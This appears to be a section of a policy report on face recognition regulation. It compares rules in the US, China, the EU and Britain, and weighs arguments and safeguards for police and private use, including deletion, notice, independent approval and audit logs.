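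In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of location records from a phone company, even though the customer had been visible to others on most of the journeys recorded. The Court reasoned that a long record of someone's movements reveals much more than any one sighting. In 2021 a federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to Baltimore, where aircraft had filmed much of the city for up to 12 hours a day. Although people appeared in the pictures only as dots, the judges held that police could identify them from their movements.

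Running face recognition once to identify a person in a photograph looks more like the older cases, but a month of sightings from every camera in a city, like the record Anna Kuznetsova bought in Moscow, looks more like *Carpenter*. Live scanning against a watchlist is hard to classify because it checks many people but keeps no record of most of them. A court that considered each scan separately, as the British judges did in *Bridges*, would probably find no Fourth Amendment search.

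American defendants have had some success in finding out how the software works. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that Francisco Arteaga, whom police had identified through a face search, was entitled to information about the algorithm, its error rates and the other candidates it had returned. That right helps only people who know that police used the software and whose cases reach a court.

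### China's 2025 rules

In March 2025, China's internet regulator and Ministry of Public Security issued national rules on face recognition, which took effect on 1 June. They mostly restrict companies and other organisations. An organisation needs a specific purpose and must show that face recognition is necessary for it. If the organisation relies on consent, people must be able to withdraw their consent, and a parent must consent for a child under 14. If another method would achieve the same purpose, the organisation can't make face recognition the only way for people to prove who they are. Anyone who holds face data on at least 100,000 people must register with the authorities.

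Organisations may install face recognition equipment in public places only where it is necessary for public security, and they must put up clear signs. The rules prohibit the equipment inside private areas such as hotel rooms, changing rooms and toilets. They don't apply to face data used to develop the technology or train algorithms.

These protections matter to a resident whose housing block requires a face scan at the gate, but they do little to restrain the police. "Public security" is a broad justification, the ministry that runs the police helped write the rules, and China's general data protection law excuses state bodies from notifying people when notice would obstruct their work. Police don't need a judge's approval to search. None of the limits would clearly have prevented the searches for Uyghurs in Sanmenxia.

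### What each regime covers

Under the Convention, the three judgments concern police use. The table shows the more specific rules in each place as of early December 2026.

| Regime | Live police use | Retrospective police use | Operator-initiated police use | Private use | Covert use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Banned, with exceptions that need authorisation | Allowed; some searches need authorisation | Depends on whether the person takes an active part | Data protection law | No separate ban; the rules for live and retrospective use apply |
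| Britain | General law and police policies | General law and police policies | General law and police policies | Data protection law | Planned covert surveillance by police needs separate authorisation |
| United States | Banned or restricted in some cities and states | Court order or warrant in some states | Few specific rules | Consent in Illinois; banned in Portland's public businesses | No general duty to tell people |
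| China | Allowed for public security, with signs | No specific limit in the 2025 rules | No specific limit in the 2025 rules | Necessity, notice and usually consent | Signs required, but police have exemptions |

Operator-initiated searches have the fewest specific rules, although officers in Britain and the United States already carry apps for them. Under the EU's definition, a search might not count as "remote" if the person stops and faces an officer's phone, because they may be taking an active part, even if they had no real choice. If the officer photographs the same person from across the road, the search probably does count as remote.

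## The arguments for banning, limiting and expanding its use

The British government's consultation on a new face recognition law, open from December 2025 to February 2026, drew detailed proposals from campaigners, academics and the official who oversees police cameras. Some want to ban most uses of the technology in public places, some would allow it only for a few serious purposes, and others want police to use it more. They disagree partly about facts, such as whether legal limits last once the cameras are installed, and partly about values, such as whether someone walking down a street has any claim to go unrecognised.

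### The case for a ban

In a 2018 essay, *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, law professor Woodrow Hartzog and philosopher Evan Selinger made the broadest demand, a complete ban that covers companies as well as governments. They argue that people can't easily hide or replace their faces, and that the cameras and the galleries of named photographs already exist. Extending a system to a new purpose therefore costs very little, and they expect any permitted use to grow.

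The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, wants governments to stop using face recognition, even on recorded images, but would let companies use it on people who opt in. Privacy International, a London charity, backed a European campaign against biometric mass surveillance in public places. The campaign opposes indiscriminate scanning, so meeting its demand would not necessarily stop a detective from searching for one suspect.

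In its response to the British consultation, Big Brother Watch starts from the principle that people need not identify themselves to police who don't suspect them of anything. A live camera checks everybody without suspicion, which the group says can never be proportionate. It wants Parliament to ban live recognition, or at least copy the EU's limits, but would still let police search recorded images for people suspected of sexual, violent, terrorist or burglary offences.

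No accuracy figure could refute the claim that suspicionless checks are wrong in themselves, because that is a value judgement, but experience can support or weaken the prediction that permitted uses will grow.

### The case for narrow use

Liberty argues that a tool can be useful for catching criminals without being necessary. The group would ban live face recognition by default, with exceptions like those in the EU's AI Act, and would never allow it at protests. An independent body would have to approve each deployment.

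JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, would allow police use only when it meets criteria set out in statute. These include reasonable suspicion connected to the particular place and the aim of preventing or detecting serious harm. Behaviour that a council has banned under a local order would not qualify.

In *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, the biometrics commissioner (Webster, 2026) proposes making it an offence to use the technology outside the rules and reserving intrusive uses for very serious crimes.

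All three accept that some searches, such as one for an abducted child, can justify the intrusion. Their position also holds only if a statute and a well-funded regulator can stop exceptional uses from becoming routine. In its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, Statewatch doubts that the EU's law will do this and calls the law's safeguards vague and open to circumvention.

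### The case for wider police use

The government wants clearer rules partly so that police can use face recognition more. In *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office concluded that existing law does not give police enough confidence to use it "at significantly greater scale". The consultation presents the technology as a continuation of older methods. Police in England and Wales had collected more than 43,000 photographs by 1872, and fingerprints first helped to convict someone in Britain in 1902.

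Supporters can point to people police might not otherwise have found. Retrospective searches led to 127 arrests after the riots of summer 2024. The Home Office reports that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Officers would have had little chance of spotting those seven in the crowd by eye, though they did not arrest the other 79 people they stopped. The Metropolitan Police shares the government's aim and plans more fixed cameras in London.

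Gikay (2026), who teaches law at Brunel University of London, argues in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* that a ban would also have prevented police from gathering the evidence needed to write good rules. This is true of evidence about effects on crime, which nobody can measure without real deployments, but a ban could exempt tests with volunteers that measure error rates and bias.

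Gikay also wants limits on its use. He worries that police would start measuring success by the number of petty crimes solved, and he doesn't think offences that carry short sentences should justify a live deployment on their own. Public opinion gives him some support. In the Home Office's survey, 88–89% of people accepted live recognition for finding terrorists and murderers, but only 56% accepted it for antisocial behaviour.

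The argument for expansion depends on the cameras preventing substantial harm, but there is little evidence from crime rates that they do. It also depends on the value judgment that a large benefit to a few people justifies a slight intrusion on very many.

| Proposal from | Live police use | Police searches of recorded images | Use by businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartzog and Selinger | Ban | Ban | Ban |
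| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Ban | Ban | Only with opt-in consent |
| Big Brother Watch | Ban, or EU limits as a minimum | Only for listed serious offences | Ban on mass use in public places |
| Liberty | Ban with EU-style exceptions | Only for listed serious offences | Separate rules |
| JUSTICE | Serious harm, with independent approval | Serious harm | Same law if the purpose is law enforcement |
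| Webster | Very serious offences | Very serious offences | Same law if the purpose is crime prevention or public safety |
| Gikay | Mainly serious harm, usually approved within the police | Wider for police galleries than for passports | Existing data protection law |
| Home Office | Where wanted people "could be present" | New law and code of practice | Separate code |

### Fewer errors, more complete tracking

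Opponents often cite mistakes. Big Brother Watch says it saw the Met's cameras misidentify children in school uniform, including two Black boys who were frightened when they were stopped. Supporters reply that better software and stricter thresholds make such errors rare. The Met recorded about one false alert for every 96 arrests in 2024–25, which supports their claim.

Better accuracy is a good reply to someone who objects only to errors, but it also makes people easier to follow. If a person passes five cameras with the best miss rates from NIST's station concourse, 35% in 2015 and 5% in 2024, and misses are independent, the chance that all five recognise them rises from 12% to 77%. Opponents can therefore object to false matches now, which harm a few people badly, and to accurate tracking in future, which could expose everyone's movements, without contradicting themselves.

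Even perfect face matching would not prevent mistakes caused by incorrect records. *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports a warning from Kaelynn Narita of the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in Britain, that errors in immigration records could lead officials to flag people wrongly.

Supporters can answer the tracking objection by pointing out that recognising someone at five cameras records their journey only if the operator searches for that person and keeps the sightings. Error rates and whether operators keep the data are empirical questions, but how many innocent people police should be allowed to stop for each arrest is a value judgement. Someone who accepts the Met's ratio may still reject tracking.

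### An officer with a good memory

Supporters see a live face recognition camera as doing the same job, only faster, as an officer who memorises photographs of wanted people and spots them in the street. Hardly anyone would object to the officer doing this. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing whom the Home Office quotes, places the technology in the tradition of fingerprints and DNA. The supporters' argument depends on the assumption that if one officer may do something, software may do it to everyone who walks past.

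Opponents reject that assumption because the act has different effects at a larger scale. Hundreds of people may see you in a city in a day, but very few could find out who you are. This is practical anonymity, and Hartzog and Selinger call the idea behind it obscurity, meaning that information is safer when it is hard to obtain. The protection came from the work needed to identify strangers rather than from any law, and face recognition removes most of that work. Checking 50,000 passers-by against a watchlist of 17,000 takes 850 million comparisons, which no team of officers could make by eye.

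The comparison between face recognition and a police officer scanning a crowd works best when the watchlist is short. If the software finds no match, police learn only that the passer-by probably isn't on the list. With a gallery of every passport holder, the same camera could name most of the crowd, which no officer has ever been able to do. The comparison is also weaker for searches of old footage, because nobody expects an officer to remember every face that passed months earlier.

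How much practical anonymity remains is an empirical question. Known cases of covert identification show that a stranger with a photograph of someone can sometimes find that person's name, but they don't establish how often. Whether the law should protect anonymity, even though it began as a side effect of human limitations, is a question of values. A supporter of face recognition might say that fugitives also benefited from anonymity and that nobody was ever promised it. An opponent might answer that people relied on it in much of their lives, including for visits to clinics, meetings and places of worship that they preferred not to explain.

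### Faces deleted at once

Police say that live systems immediately delete the image of anyone who doesn't match, but they may still keep the video. According to Gikay, the Met deletes the biometric data immediately or within 24 hours but keeps the CCTV footage for 31 days, then deletes it automatically without anyone viewing it. Immigration officials keep no footage from their live deployments, which is a stronger protection because software could compute new templates from a stored recording and search for someone who was not on the original watchlist.

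Complete deletion prevents the camera from building a record of where people go. Liberty, which opposes most live use, considers immediate deletion good practice and wants the law to require it. Deletion now depends largely on policy and on how operators configure the system, and operators could change both without replacing any cameras.

Face recognition still checks people who pass the camera, even if it then deletes their data. Suppose guards at a station asked every passenger for identity papers and forgot each name a second later. Some passengers would feel they had lost nothing, while others would object to having to satisfy a guard before catching a train. The Court of Appeal took something like the first view when it called the effect on Ed Bridges negligible. Big Brother Watch takes the second. Their dispute could remain even if they agreed on every technical detail.

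Deleting people's data also reassures them only if they believe it happens. Pedestrians can't inspect the system, so someone afraid of being seen at a political meeting may stay away even if the data is always deleted. Deletion gives little protection to people whom the system flags if, as Big Brother Watch says, police keep photographs of them even when they take no further action.

### Limits after the cameras are up

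People supply passport photographs in order to travel, but police have also searched them with face recognition. The Home Office keeps the photographs for 80 years, and police had been searching them since at least 2019 when journalists revealed the practice in 2024. Liberty cites more than a thousand such searches in two years, along with 110 searches of the immigration database in 2024. Officials had described the use of passport photographs as "not high risk". The government's consultation then asked in what circumstances police should be allowed to search these databases.

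Live recognition has also spread from police work to administrative immigration enforcement. In January 2026, while the consultation was still open, the government announced 40 more police vans. Liberty (2026) said this undermined the consultation, and JUSTICE asked ministers to pause the rollout until the consultation had finished.

British DNA records are a counterexample to opponents' claim that this history proves limits fail. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain could not indefinitely keep the DNA and fingerprints of people who had not been convicted. Parliament passed a law in 2012 that set retention rules, and the authorities deleted more than 1.7 million DNA profiles. Also in 2012, the High Court ruled against the indefinite retention of innocent people's custody photographs, but that ruling had much less effect. Police left it to individuals to ask for deletion,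 according to Big Brother Watch, and many of the photographs are still in the national database.

The two cases differ in other ways, but they suggest that limits last longer when a statute requires deletion than when police decide how to respond to a judgment. This supports narrow use more than a complete ban, and suggests that commitments in police policies are less reliable than those in an Act.

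Even a law regulating face recognition can leave room for its use to expand. Gikay would let police add people wanted for minor offences to a watchlist if the deployment is mainly aimed at serious offenders. Big Brother Watch wants the law to forbid this. The camera would scan the same crowd either way, but a longer watchlist could produce more false alerts. If police added 16,000 other people to a list of 1,000 serious offenders, and false alerts rose in proportion to the list, there would be 17 times as many. Most stops might then concern people for whom police could not have justified the deployment.

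Researchers can check whether the permitted uses of face recognition grow over time, and the British record is mixed. Better records can't settle how much crime prevention to give up now in case a later government misuses the system, because that is a value judgement.

### Opting out

People can avoid a live face recognition camera only if they know about it in advance and have another way to go. In its guidance, the College of Policing tells forces to announce deployments and put up signs so that people can choose not to enter the zone of recognition. Liberty found that a police post on X announcing a deployment in Croydon that same day had 350 views two days later. People who need to enter a hospital or school also cannot avoid a camera that covers its only entrance.

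Looking away has never been a reliable way to opt out, and it helps less now that the best software can match many faces seen in profile. Covering the face works better but may attract attention. In February 2026 JUSTICE urged the government to drop a proposed offence of concealing one's identity at protests. If police can use face recognition at a protest where masks are illegal, the only way to opt out is not to attend. Nobody can opt out of a retrospective search of a picture someone else took.

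Hartzog and Selinger argue in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* that even explicitly agreeing to face recognition would not be valid consent, because people can't foresee how others will use their face data, and because each person who agrees helps to make face recognition normal for those who would refuse.

Supporters can reply that crime prevention doesn't usually depend on consent, and that a watchlist would be pointless if wanted people could opt out. This reply is strong when police use the cameras. If it is right, police should defend the cameras as necessary and stop suggesting that people who walk past a sign have agreed to be scanned. The reply is much weaker for shops. Big Brother Watch cites European guidance that generally requires businesses to get explicit consent, which would mean providing a separate entrance for customers who refuse.

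It is also difficult to refuse a face scan from an officer's phone. Police in Britain have no general power to make people give their names, but the app may identify someone who declines to answer. Big Brother Watch found that in South Wales non-white people were almost four times as likely as white people to be scanned this way. Under that force's policy, one ground for a scan is that a person can't give their details, which could apply to people who speak little English.

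Police could test at each site whether people can realistically avoid recognition. Deciding whether people should be able to avoid it requires a value judgement, and the answer may differ between a police search for a murderer and a supermarket's search for shoplifters.

### Testing the safeguards

Most proposals for limited use rely on similar safeguards. In this table, covert use means any search the person doesn't know about, whether by an official or a private individual.

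| Safeguard | Live police use | Retrospective police use | Covert use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs and notice | Help people who have another route | No help, because the picture already exists | Incompatible with secrecy |
| Warrant or other independent approval | Practical for each deployment | Practical for sensitive galleries, hard for every search | Restrains officials, not stalkers |
| Watchlist or gallery limits | Fewer false alerts, but just as many people scanned | Can exclude passports and people never charged | Little effect on galleries copied from the web |
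| Audit logs | Show who was on the list and what threshold police used | Can expose improper searches | Vital for official searches, usually missing for private ones |
| Private-sector rules | Stop police from borrowing a shop's system to avoid their own rules | Control what footage police can obtain | Can restrict face search engines if regulators enforce them |

Liberty wants police to publish notice of live deployments 14 days ahead, in a central register as well as on social media. This would help people who want to avoid the cameras, including some wanted by the police, so a force that gives useful notice will catch fewer people.

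Independent approval is easier to arrange than its critics suggest, at least for live use, because the Met carried out only about four deployments a week (203 in a year). Gikay considers approval by a senior police officer sufficient in most cases and sees no evidence that the present system fails. But that officer works for the force that wants to use the cameras, and outsiders rarely see the requests.

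Police make more than 25,000 retrospective searches of the national database each month, and Liberty accepts that independent approval for retrospective use is not feasible. Big Brother Watch would require such approval whenever the picture comes from outside the police, which would probably cover most searches, since most of the pictures come from CCTV or phones. The known searches of passport photographs numbered only about ten a week, so a judge or regulator could easily review each one. Gikay would require independent approval to search such databases for minor offences but not for murder or rape.

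Watchlists need to be limited to people likely to be in the area, as well as limited in size. Liberty found that every Met watchlist in 2025 had between 14,919 and 16,883 people, with almost no variation across London. If police chose people for each area, the lists should vary more. A regulator could take a random sample of names and ask the force why it expected each person to be there.

Audit logs work only if somebody checks them against other records. The officer in Evansville who misused Clearview entered real case numbers, so his searches would have looked proper in a simple log. The Met's computers accessed PimEyes 2,337 times in three months, and Big Brother Watch says officers did not have to make official records of their searches.

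Webster suggests that organisations could audit themselves while the regulator checks samples. If, hypothetically, one in 1,000 of the 25,000 monthly searches were improper and the regulator examined a random 1%, it would have about a 22% chance of picking at least one improper search in a given month, and about 95% over a year. Random checks can therefore show that misuse exists, but these would miss about 99% of the improper searches, and so most of the people affected.

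Covert police surveillance falls under a separate law in Britain, and the Home Office left it out of the consultation. The research project PROBabLE Futures, in its *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* (2026), wants one set of risk levels for overt and covert activities, with an independent regulator approving the riskiest in advance. This would make it harder for an agency to escape a strict rule by relabelling an operation. Neither approach would stop a private person from searching for a stranger's face at home, because that requires action against the search engine.

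Rules for businesses matter even to people worried only about the police. Facewatch, a company that supplies live recognition to British shops, lets its customers share watchlists, so an accusation in one shop can lead to a ban from others nearby. Big Brother Watch helped a woman whom a shop had put on a watchlist after wrongly accusing her of stealing painkillers worth 39p. Gikay would leave businesses to the data protection regulator, which can punish them. In 2023, however, the regulator found that Facewatch had broken the law but took no further regulatory action, according to Big Brother Watch.

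Police have also used private cameras. For two years, the company that manages Granary Square in London had a secret agreement to share photographs with the Met, and in 2018 Greater Manchester Police secretly ran live recognition for six months at the Trafford Centre, a large shopping centre. Page, in *Two cameras, two rules*, proposes consistent standards for police and private live systems. Liberty would keep separate rules for businesses but apply the police rules to any match that a business passes to an officer. This would prevent police from using shops' matches to avoid their own rules, but a shop acting alone could still exclude people on weaker evidence than an officer would need.
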